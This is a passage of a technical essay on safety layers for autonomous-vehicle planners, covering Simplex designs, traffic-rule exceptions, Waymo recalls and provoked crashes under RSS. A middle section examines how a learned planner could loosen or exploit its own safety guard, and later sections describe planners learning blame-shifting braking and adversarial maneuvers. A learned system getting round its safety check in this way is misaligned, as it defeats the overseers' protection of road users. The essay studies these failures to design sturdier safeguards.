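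This was a favourable test because the reward was highest at a gap of 2 seconds, well above the layer's 1.6-second limit, so the planner had no incentive to drive up to the limit. Rewarding speed would make the test harder. Kuutti and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty, which learned more slowly, but they did not report how it drove after the layer was removed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the penalty kept the planner from depending on the layer.

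*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports less encouraging results from a snake game, in which players were trained with or without a shield. When the shield was removed, the players trained without it did best, even though some of those trained with it had lost 100 points for every blocked action. This is possibly because the shield blocked moves that might lead to trouble later, so the players trained with it never experienced the moves that caused an immediate crash.

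Engineers can also withdraw the safety layer gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which does not involve driving, the probability that the shield acted fell slowly from 1 to 0. The learner still performed about as well as it had with the shield, and much better than one that never had a shield, although some safety violations remained. Training a driving planner this way should take place in a simulator.

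There is less evidence on RSS itself. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) mentions a study that used RSS to block a reinforcement learner's unsafe actions during both training and testing. Keeping RSS on throughout matches the theory of Oh and colleagues, but without a test with RSS off, we can't tell how much the planner depends on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) argues that rules such as RSS are not enough when other drivers behave unexpectedly. Adding a module that had learned from past driving data led to significantly fewer collisions, but this result measures the effect of a second safety layer, not how the planner responds to the first.

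### A second attempt for the planner

Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 design by Bansal and colleagues, sends the planner feedback about a problem while the car is driving. The safety layer checks the planner's action. If the action breaches any limits, the layer converts those limits into a form the planner can use, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests another action. If the second action passes the same check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the layer uses its own safe action.

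The safety theorem states that, under the three assumptions described earlier, the chosen action always belongs to S(x), the set of actions that satisfy the safety limits in the car's current state x. The theorem still holds if the planner makes a second attempt, because that attempt must pass the same check as the first. If the planner ignores the returned limits, the car will still be safe, though it may brake unnecessarily.

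The safety layer can also use information from the learned system. Perception Simplex has no lane data, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex takes lane positions from the learned system and divides the road into zones. The car brakes for an obstacle the learned system missed in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those farther away.

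Bansal and colleagues let the layer use the learned lane detector's output only if no information flows in either direction between the lane detector and the obstacle detector that the layer checks. Blocking flow from the lane detector to the obstacle detector prevents the shared failures described earlier, and blocking the reverse flow avoids a feedback loop that their analysis does not cover.

Under this condition, the car remains protected if only the learned obstacle detector fails. If the lane detector also fails, neither design guarantees safety, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the layer. The probability of unsafe driving is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.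 If f₁ is 0.2 and f₂ and f₃ are both 0.5, the risk is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with no layer.

Bansal and colleagues compare relying on the lane detector to relying on the brakes, since a car needs both to drive safely anyway. But brakes are easier to verify, because engineers can test them against a clear specification. Requiring that neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector use the other's output also provides less protection than it seems to in an end-to-end model, where the two often share the network's early layers and a fault there can affect both.

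The tests covered each direction of communication separately. In CARLA, each version used the TransFuser++ planner and drove 10 runs in each of two scenes. In one scene, an undetected obstacle was in the car's lane. The car hit it in every run without a safety layer and never hit it with either Simplex design. No run completed the route, because the test ended when the car came to a full stop. In the other scene, the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane. No version crashed, but Perception Simplex completed 10% of runs, while the version with lane data completed 70%. The lane-data version's completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a safety layer.

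Bansal and colleagues could not use TransFuser++ in the second-attempt test because, as an end-to-end model, it has no input for constraints such as the position of an obstacle to plan around. They instead used a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). Runs succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake.

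These results show that better communication can reduce unnecessary stops, but they provide little evidence about how a learned planner adapts. To simulate a missed obstacle in CARLA, Bansal and colleagues recorded the planner's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the commands could not change in response to an override.

A planner that accepts text could receive constraints more easily, but it might not use them. Jain and colleagues gave facts about the scene to two learned components, one that ranked a planner's candidate paths and one that generated new paths. Neither detectably benefited. The safety layer should therefore check the planner's second attempt even if the planner's written reasoning repeats the constraint correctly.

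### Can the planner loosen its own check?

The guard described by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues checks for obstacles only in a corridor around the planner's intended path, and the corridor's width also depends on the planner's output. If the path shows a sustained move to one side, the guard treats it as steering around an obstacle and narrows the corridor. Without this narrowing, the guard might keep stopping the car beside an obstacle that the car could safely pass.

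The same feature could weaken the guard. Suppose the corridor normally extends 1.5 metres to each side of the path and narrows to 1 metre when the car appears to be going around something. An obstacle 1.2 metres from the path would count as a threat only when the corridor was at its normal width. If the car strayed from its path while the corridor was narrower, it could hit that obstacle.

A planner could get past the guard by accident, through ordinary adaptation, or through deliberate exploitation. In the published tests, it could only have happened by accident, because TransFuser v6 had finished training before anyone added the guard. Adaptation could occur if engineers trained the planner further with the guard active and rewarded progress. Paths that looked like detours might then earn more reward because the guard blocked them less often, and the planner could come to produce them more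 often without representing the guard or aiming to defeat it. Deliberate exploitation would require a planner that models the guard and chooses its output to get past it.

The lane-keeping experiment by Politowicz and colleagues is evidence of ordinary adaptation. None of these driving experiments found deliberate exploitation, but none was designed to test for it. A direct test would train one planner with the narrowing rule and another with a fixed corridor, then count how often each planned a detour that the car did not follow. If the planner trained with the narrowing rule did this more often, that would show it had learned to exploit the rule, though not that it did so deliberately.

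A safer design lets the planner influence only how cautious the layer is, within proven limits. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested one with simulated small-scale racing cars. Their layer limits how quickly the car may use up its clearance, measured as the room left during its best emergency stop. The clearance may shrink by up to 55% per control step when the track looks familiar to the planner, but by only 8% when it looks completely unfamiliar. Every setting in this range is safe if the layer's model of the car is right, so wrongly judging the planner reliable makes the layer less cautious but not unsafe.

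On a track with the expected grip, the planner crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a safety layer and in none with any version of the layer. When Borquez and Fisac reduced the grip without updating the layer to match, the safety proof no longer applied. The planner then crashed 10 times in 60 laps with the layer fixed at its loosest setting. With the adjustable layer it did not crash, and it was half a second a lap faster than with the layer fixed at its strictest setting. The adjustable layer succeeded partly because of the track, since its familiarity measure could not detect the loss of grip but the corners that looked unfamiliar were also the ones where grip mattered most.

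The guard could apply the same principle by never narrowing its corridor below the car's width plus a proven margin for steering error. A misleading path could still make the guard less cautious, but it could not leave an obstacle the car was about to hit outside the corridor, as long as the car stayed within that margin of its path.

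## What happens when the situation calls for breaking a traffic rule?

What happens depends on whether the envelope enforces the rule. Collision rules, such as keeping a safe distance, limit how the car moves around things it could hit. Traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light or not crossing a solid line, apply even on an empty road. RSS and SFF consist of collision rules, so they leave most questions of traffic law to the planner or another layer. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also enforces some traffic rules and has no way to make an exception. The car will sometimes get stuck if nothing on board can declare an exception, but letting the planner do so means the car will sometimes break the law by mistake.

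### A lorry blocking the lane

If a lorry breaks down in the car's lane, the only way past may be to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane.

RSS has no rule against crossing the line, but it requires the car to keep the ordinary safe distance from oncoming traffic. If the car passes at 5 metres per second while another approaches at 13, the formula with the earlier values requires 47 metres between them. Mobileye explains that a car may also break rules about lane lines or shoulders to avoid a sudden crash, provided it doesn't cause another. That permission is part of the evasive duty, which does not apply here because the car can stop behind the lorry.

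If the car needs 25 metres of the oncoming lane to pass the lorry, it takes 5 seconds, during which the oncoming car covers 65 metres. To finish with a safe distance of 47 metres between them, the car must start with at least 137 metres clear. If it starts with 60, RSS allows the move, but the distance becomes unsafe in less than a second and both cars have to brake. They stop facing each other next to the lorry. RSS has prevented a crash, but the planner has to judge whether the car may cross the line and when it can get through.

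Nistér and colleagues include solid dividing lines among the traffic rules that SFF leaves out, so SFF allows the pass as long as the cars' claimed sets don't touch. At these speeds, the sets touch when the cars are 19 metres apart, assuming both brake at 5 metres per second squared and ignoring response time. But SFF would also let the car wait behind the lorry forever, because staying still never violates it.

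The 2026 guard has no rule about lane markings either, yet it blocked the detour into the oncoming lane described earlier, because no permitted command would follow the planner's path. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not identify the rule responsible, but it is most likely the obstacle rule, since an oncoming car on the planned path is never clearly pulling away. Stopping may well have prevented a crash, but the car then waited until time ran out, so a collision rule can leave a car stuck just as a traffic rule can.

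### An officer waving the car through a red light

Now suppose the traffic light is red, but a police officer has stopped the cross traffic and waves the car through.

The guard keeps the car at the stop line even if an officer directs it through a red light. Its red-light rule brakes less firmly when the network's confidence that the light is red is low, but it has no input for an officer who overrules the light. If the planner correctly interprets the officer's signal and applies the throttle, the guard replaces that command with braking. The officer may also trigger a second rule, which requires the car to give way to anyone on foot in the area it is about to cross. When several rules apply, the guard applies the strictest limit.

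RSS does not forbid entering a junction on red, but its safe distances depend on who has priority. If an officer waves the car through and the software still gives priority to the waiting cross traffic, the car may go only if it can clear the junction before any of that traffic could get there. A stationary car 10 metres from the crossing point, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, would take 3.2 seconds to reach that point. For the car to drive through normally, the software has to recognise that the officer has changed the priority.

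SFF ignores the light, treats the officer as a person to avoid and leaves the question of who goes first to the yielding layer.

An envelope without traffic rules cannot trap the car at the light, but it also can't stop a planner from running a red light on an apparently empty road, which is one of the mistakes the guard's designers wanted to prevent.

### Ranking rules by importance

Engineers can also include a traffic rule without making it absolute. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes one method, which the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives a possible outcome x a score r(x) for how badly x breaks the rule, where 0 means full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than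 y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y breaks more than x does.

The order can be partial, leaving some pairs of rules unranked. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and let manufacturers add others.

The table shows illustrative scores for three ways of dealing with the lorry.

| Plan | Collisions | Time blocked beyond one minute | Distance over the line | Time lost |
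|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten minutes for a tow truck | 0 | 540 s | 0 m | 600 s |
| Pass when the road is clear | 0 | 0 s | 25 m | 25 s |
| Pass now and hit an oncoming car | 1 | 0 s | 25 m | 5 s |

If the rules are, in order, to avoid collisions, not cross the solid line and save time, the best plan for a car blocked by a lorry is to wait ten minutes. If saving time ranked above not crossing the line, the car would pass the lorry, but it would also cross a solid line to save one second behind a cyclist. A fourth rule, against staying blocked for more than a minute, solves both problems if it ranks just below avoiding collisions. The car then passes the lorry but stays behind the cyclist, because a slow cyclist doesn't block it.

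A strict order also handles small risks badly. If passing the lorry had a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision and waiting had none, a top rule that minimised this chance would keep the car waiting however long the delay. An envelope can avoid this if every plan that keeps the RSS distances scores 0 on the collision rule, because the lower rules can then decide among those plans.

*Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (Tumova, Hall and colleagues, 2013) takes a related approach to a car that cannot reach its goal without breaking a rule. Its algorithm finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. A car using it would cross the line as late as it could and return as soon as it was past the lorry.

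Janssen and colleagues, whose layer can steer as well as brake, instead use priorities to make each rule a default that a more specific, higher-priority rule can replace. For example, the car normally has right of way at a junction, loses it if the light is red, and gets it back once it is in the junction. The car may normally cross a dashed line, but not one that separates it from oncoming traffic.

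These defaults cover only exceptions that someone has written down, and the published list includes neither a blocked lane nor a police officer. Driving in an oncoming lane adds 3 to a path's risk, and the layer takes over when the risk reaches 0.7, so any planned detour around the lorry would trigger it. The second planner would then look for a less risky path, and might stay behind the lorry or cross the line itself. It is unclear which it would do, because the published tests include no such case.

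### Letting a language model judge the exception

The main argument for using a language model to handle exceptions to traffic rules is that nobody can list them all in advance. In August 2026 Waymo gave the example of an officer's hand signals at a crash site, which its vision-language model interprets in context to give the planner "hints". Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, but speed matters less here because a car stopped at a red light can wait another second.

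Waymo does not explain how such a hint takes effect when its validation layer also enforces traffic laws. The layer needs some way to recognise that the officer's signal has changed what the law requires. The language model in *SanDRA* has less power because it cannot waive the traffic rules that limit its choice of manoeuvre.

If a model can waive a rule, the rule is only as reliable as the model. Suppose a car meets 20 red lights an hour, and an officer overrules one in 10,000 of them. The model recognises every real officer, but at one in 10,000 of the other lights it mistakes a gesture for permission to go. The car then runs a red light by mistake about once every 500 hours, as often as it correctly obeys an officer. Half of the exceptions it makes are mistakes, even though the model is almost always right. Current models may do much worse, since false statements were far more common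 than one in 10,000 in the tests by Jain and colleagues. A passenger could also invent an emergency to get a rule waived.

Part of this problem goes away if the model can waive traffic rules but never collision rules. A car that wrongly entered a junction on red would then still have to keep its RSS or SFF distances from everything it detected. But the two kinds of rule can't be fully separated, because some traffic rules protect people the car has not yet detected. For example, drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child might run out from behind it. A distance rule may take effect only once the car detects the child, when it may be too late to stop.

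### School buses

Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake in autumn 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed" while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

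The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) cites Texas officials, who had reported a higher count of at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

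The cars had made two errors: they misjudged whether they were blocking anyone, and they gave too much weight to moving out of the way. The update addressed the second error, so that moving out of the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus. With the right ranking, the first error would have been harmless, because a car that wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus would still have stayed stopped. A good ranking can therefore protect against such misjudgments, provided that they concern the less important rule.

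In the same filing, Waymo noted that the sensors and software for avoiding people and collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. This is an argument for having a separate collision layer, and it is partly persuasive. But Waymo also accepted that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting.

The violations continued after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet made a finding on the cause, and Waymo says it has had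 no citations since March.

### Freeway closures and police signals

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more entered a work area near San Francisco by driving between the cones. Waymo said the cars in the May incidents may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, or may have failed to recognise the zone.

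These causes need different remedies. Engineers can change the order of the rules if a car recognises a closure but ranks it too low, but reordering won't help if the car doesn't recognise the closure, because the closure rule then never applies. Waymo's June update to 3,871 vehicles tried to address both causes, and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

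The incidents then started again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the last three, cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

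California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports the DMV's finding that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Highway 101 site. That is relevant to how well the cars avoid collisions, but the DMV was concerned about them entering places where people were working.

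At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One deals with the closed lanes, for now by keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and Rivers reports that Waymo had no remedy for this yet. Any system that lets a car pass a red light on an officer's signal also depends on reading hand signals.

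Neither of the two earlier recall filings mentions Waymo's validation layer. The layer may have missed the bus signals and cones, which would be a shared perception failure of the kind described above. Or it may have accepted the planner's reasons for going ahead, in which case it allowed the planner's mistaken exceptions to the traffic rules.

### Asking a person

Waymo's cars can also request advice from a remote worker. The worker might recognise an exception that the software misses, but can also be wrong.

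The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a mistake in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

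Remote help can also be too slow. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting. According to Fortune (2025), cars stopped in place or pulled over, some blocking junctions, and Waymo suspended its service until the following evening.

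The cars already had the right rule for dark signals, so the extra confirmation caused the delay. A check that works for one car at an unusual junction can fail when hundreds of cars need it at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could act more decisively, which makes them less likely to get stuck but more dependent on their own decisions.

### What the law allows

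Traffic law already includes many of the exceptions that a driver needs. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey traffic signals unless an officer directs otherwise or they must disobey to avoid a collision or deal with another emergency. In Germany, a police officer's signals take precedence over other traffic rules, but drivers must still take care. Under these laws, a car can legally pass a stationary vehicle or follow an officer's signal in some cases where a simpler rule would forbid it, and a safety layer that stops the car in those cases is enforcing an incomplete version of the law.

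Engineers can add these exceptions to an envelope, but the car still has to recognise when they apply. A lorry waiting in a queue and one that has broken down may look the same for the first minute. The exceptions are also narrow. Texas law, which the NTSB cites in the Austin case, requires drivers to stay stopped until the school bus moves, its signals stop or its driver waves them on. It has no exception for a driver who believes the car is in the way of the bus.

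The law can also require a car to move. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to automated vehicles. Any already inside must leave, and a company whose cars stay may have its permit restricted or suspended. If the only way out is past a red light or over a solid line, a safety layer that allows no exceptions to traffic rules could keep the car from obeying the order.

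Germany has the most specific answer for driverless cars. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must first put itself in a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be remote, and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out.

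This arrangement lets a person waive a traffic rule while the car keeps its own check against collisions. It works well in the lorry case because the supervisor can approve crossing the line and the car can still wait for oncoming traffic. It might not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the person was wrong about the bus's signals and a check for people in the car's path might have found nobody.

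## Can someone be made to crash while the automated vehicle stays formally blameless?

An automated vehicle can make someone crash and stay formally blameless, because the RSS proof rules out collisions only if everyone follows the rules. When someone breaks them and a collision results, the rules determine who is formally at fault. Many drivers break them much of the time by following too closely. Anyone who wants to cause a crash without being blamed can look for such a driver and turn the breach into a collision. Other road users can do this to an automated car, and the car's planner can do it to them, even unintentionally, if its training never discouraged it.

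### Braking in front of a tailgater

Suppose an automated car and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second. The automated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, by which time the gap has shrunk to 11 metres and the automated car has slowed to 8 metres per second. The driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The cars collide about 2.4 seconds after the automated car began braking, at a closing speed of about 13.7 metres per second, or 49 kilometres an hour.

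If b_max is 8, the automated car kept to its basic proper response, which limits how hard a front car may brake but not why it brakes. The rear car should have kept a gap of 38.3 metres, even assuming that it would not speed up while its driver reacted. In its guide to common crash types, Mobileye gives the front car "the liberty to brake up to the maximum braking force" and blames the rear car for any collision. The rear car is also to blame under SFF, because Nistér and colleagues argue that a front car must keep its right to brake and that the follower therefore has sole responsibility.

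Yet the front car could have prevented this crash by braking at no more than 4.6 metres per second squared, which would have let the rear car stop in time. The front car would then have needed 43 metres to stop instead of 25. That longer distance would be harmless on an empty road but too long if a child were standing 30 metres ahead, and the basic rules treat both cases alike.

### Does the evasive duty forbid it?

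The evasive duty in RSS could forbid such braking, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define that duty as beginning only after the other road user has failed to respond properly.

Suppose the automated car assumes that the driver behind will respond within half a second. It then needs only 18.3 metres behind it, so the 20-metre gap counts as safe. The gap becomes unsafe within a tenth of a second of the automated car starting to brake, and the driver behind then has half a second to respond. At 0.58 seconds that driver is still not braking and has therefore failed to respond in time. The automated car is now travelling at 15.3 metres per second, with 18.6 metres behind it.

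If the road ahead is clear and the automated car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it can release the brakes and speed up. The gap then never falls below 13 metres, provided the rear car holds its speed, as the duty's forecast assumes. Because a legal manoeuvre exists, RSS requires the car to perform one. The car must stop braking altogether or move out of the way, since braking more gently would not satisfy the duty. The duty also applies early enough to prevent the crash.

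If the automated car instead assumes a response time of 1.5 seconds, a driver who has been following at 20 metres for longer than that has already failed to respond in time. The definitions, read literally, then require the automated car to restore a safe distance before anyone brakes. It could do so by accelerating for 2.3 seconds, to 24.6 metres per second.

This reading would let a tailgater make an automated car speed up from 72 to 89 kilometres an hour, which may be why Mobileye's guide does not apply it to ordinary following. The duty also does not apply when no legal manoeuvre exists, for example when traffic ahead is slow and no lane is free. SFF has no such duty. Whether an envelope forbids needless hard braking therefore depends on which model the car uses, how its engineers interpret the definitions and how much room the car has.

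### Why a planner might learn to do it

A planner could learn to brake like this without any hostile aim. Engineers might penalise it in training for collisions that are its fault, but not for being hit from behind. If braking hard at the slightest doubt prevents a few at-fault collisions, such training favours hard braking.

Common scoring rules allow this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, classifies collisions much as the widely used nuPlan benchmark does. The tested car is not at fault if it is stationary, or if another vehicle hits it from behind, unless it was changing lanes. How hard the car braked is not a factor, so the automated car in the example would not be at fault. The rules are stricter than RSS about pedestrians and cyclists, since any contact with one counts as the car's fault.

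A front car can also cause a crash without being in it. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulated a line of cars on a busy motorway. An attacker drove the first car, and the others used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A search program varied the attacker's throttle and brakes until two of the following cars hit each other while the attacker stayed clear. In one successful pattern, the attacker sped up, the followers accelerated to close the gap, and the attacker then braked hard. Longer following distances prevented these crashes.

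The followers were set to keep distances of at most 15 metres at speeds of 20 metres per second or more. Under the standard RSS values they would all have been in breach, so the victims would formally have been at fault. The attacker was not in the collision, so if a learned planner made the same speed changes, a score based on its own collisions would not record any problem.

### Provoking the automated car

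Insurance fraudsters have long provoked collisions with human drivers. In the "swoop and squat", one car cuts in front of the victim and brakes, so that the victim hits it from behind and appears to be at fault.

RSS is a fairly good defence against the simplest kind of staged crash. Suppose a fraudster cuts in 25 metres ahead of an automated car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The cut-in is closer than the standard 40.4 metres, so the fraudster is formally at fault. The evasive duty also allows the automated car to brake just as hard. If it does so after half a second, it travels only 10 metres further than the fraudster and stops 15 metres behind. To force a collision, the fraudster would have to cut in much closer, and the car's cameras would record it.

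The danger then moves to the traffic behind, because a driver following too closely may hit the automated car if it stops this hard. That driver is formally at fault, the automated car is blameless, and the fraudster can drive away untouched. A fraudster who wanted money from the crash could put an accomplice in the car behind, but the accomplice would bear the formal fault for hitting the automated car, so the scheme would need a false account of what happened.

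More elaborate manoeuvres exploit weaknesses in the automated car's software. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues searched for manoeuvres that make an automated car crash while the attacker obeys traffic signals, stays on the correct side of the road, keeps a safe distance and hits nobody. In simulation they found 219 successful attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 on Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The 341 attacks fell into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. The automated car hit a third party's vehicle in 57.8% of the attacks, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a static object in 7%.

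In one attack, a car running openpilot was following the attacker at 36 kilometres an hour. The attacker braked, then sped up and turned right. The attacker's car had blocked the camera's view of a bend for about a second, and openpilot drove straight on, over the pavement and into a concrete wall. A human driver would probably have remembered the bend. A safety layer with its own obstacle detector might still have braked for the wall, but under RSS the attacker would not have been at fault, having only slowed down and turned.

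Song and colleagues describe a similar real incident in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered off the road when another vehicle passed on its left, forcing the Tesla's driver to take over. The other driver may have been inconsiderate but did not seem malicious.

Human drivers are vulnerable to such tricks too, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out two differences. An attack that works on one automated car can work on every car with the same software, and its result is more predictable, so the attacker is less likely to be hit. People can also exploit an automated car's predictable caution in milder ways, such as standing in front of a robotaxi to stop it.

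### A collision with no improper moment

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows how a car can comply with RSS throughout a run that ends in a collision. A simulated car approached a crosswalk while a search program controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The program earned a higher reward when the movements and errors that led to a collision were more likely.

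In one run, the car braked strongly, but the pedestrian hit its front corner. The car's behaviour was proper under RSS at every time step. In another run, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. The pedestrian was approaching sideways, and the car met its duty by not moving sideways itself.

Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences from the search and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common type, the car was not at fault. They then changed the reward to favour collisions that followed improper behaviour by the car. In every collision found this way, the car behaved improperly at some point, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

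These results show that a car can behave properly and still collide, but they are weaker evidence that the car should have done better. The program could make the pedestrian walk into a car that was already braking, which few real pedestrians would do. Corso and colleagues also used only the RSS rules for distances along and across the road, not those that give pedestrians priority. The verdict covers only what the car did once the situation was dangerous, not whether slowing down earlier would have helped.

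### Newer searches for avoidable crashes

More recent studies try to separate crashes that a good driver would have avoided from unavoidable ones. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated crashes, keeping the attacking car's path unchanged and letting a reference driver control the automated car's speed. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they attributed the original crash to the automated car.

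The table gives the paper's results for an RSS reference driver on city traffic. CARS is the paper's search method, designed to find avoidable crashes. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker accelerated, braked or turned more sharply than the paper's limits for plausible driving.

| Search method | Crashes the RSS driver avoided | Implausible time steps |
|---|---|---|
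| STRIVE | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 97.1% | 0.04% |

In nearly 94% of the crashes found by STRIVE, a car that braked as RSS requires would have crashed anyway. Real attackers might not be able to cause all of these crashes, because over a third of the attacker's motion was implausible. But even with CARS, the RSS driver avoided only 70.7% of crashes at roundabouts. The reference drivers could brake but not steer, and braking helps less when another car approaches from the side.

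Whether the automated car is held responsible also depends on which model of a reference driver is used. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with the fuzzy safety model from UN Regulation 157 and a Japanese model of a competent, careful driver. All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, the automated car was responsible according to at least one model and blameless according to another.

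*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test. It counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. By this measure, 39.8% of the crashes it found for CARLA's built-in traffic controller were avoidable, compared with 84.1% for a learned controller from the TransFuser family. The test is demanding because its stopping distance excludes reaction time. At 20 metres per second, it requires 32 metres, whereas RSS with the standard values requires 65.4 metres for a stationary obstacle. Even so, the result suggests that most of the learned controller's crashes were not simply forced on it.

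None of this measures how often a planner provokes others. A direct test would keep the automated car within RSS, surround it with ordinary human-like drivers, and count the crashes that disappear when it brakes more gently. If the assumptions of the RSS proof hold, at least one other driver must have broken the RSS rules in each of these crashes. The test would show how much of the harm the automated car could still have prevented.

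### Rear-end crashes on the road

In 2020 Waymo published details of 47 collisions from about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a person at the wheel. Eighteen were real, and the other 29 were simulations of what would have happened if the person had not taken over. In 14 of the 18 real collisions, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car.

A high share of rear-end impacts does not prove that the car brakes badly. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If an automated car avoids 60 of the other 70 crashes but none of those 30, it has 40 crashes over the same distance. The share of impacts from behind rises from 30% to 75%, although their number is still 30.

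A better measure is the number of such impacts per mile, compared with human drivers on the same streets. To find out whether braking contributed, investigators would also need to know how hard the car braked in each case, what it was braking for and how close the other vehicle was. For example, braking hard for a plastic bag may have contributed to a crash, but braking did not contribute if the car had already been waiting at a red light for ten seconds.

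Waymo's record also contains a likely attempt at provocation. In one of the simulated collisions, another driver swerved in front of the Waymo car and braked hard with nothing ahead, which Waymo considered consistent with an "antagonistic motive". If the person at the wheel had not intervened, the Waymo car would have hit the other car at about 1 mile an hour. This was the only one of the 16 real and simulated rear-end collisions in which the Waymo car would have been behind.

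### Formal fault and legal fault

Hasuo describes assigning liability as one of the first uses of RSS. After a collision, whoever broke the responsibility principles is liable, and a vehicle that respected them is not. This would help manufacturers, who currently cannot tell how far their liability extends.

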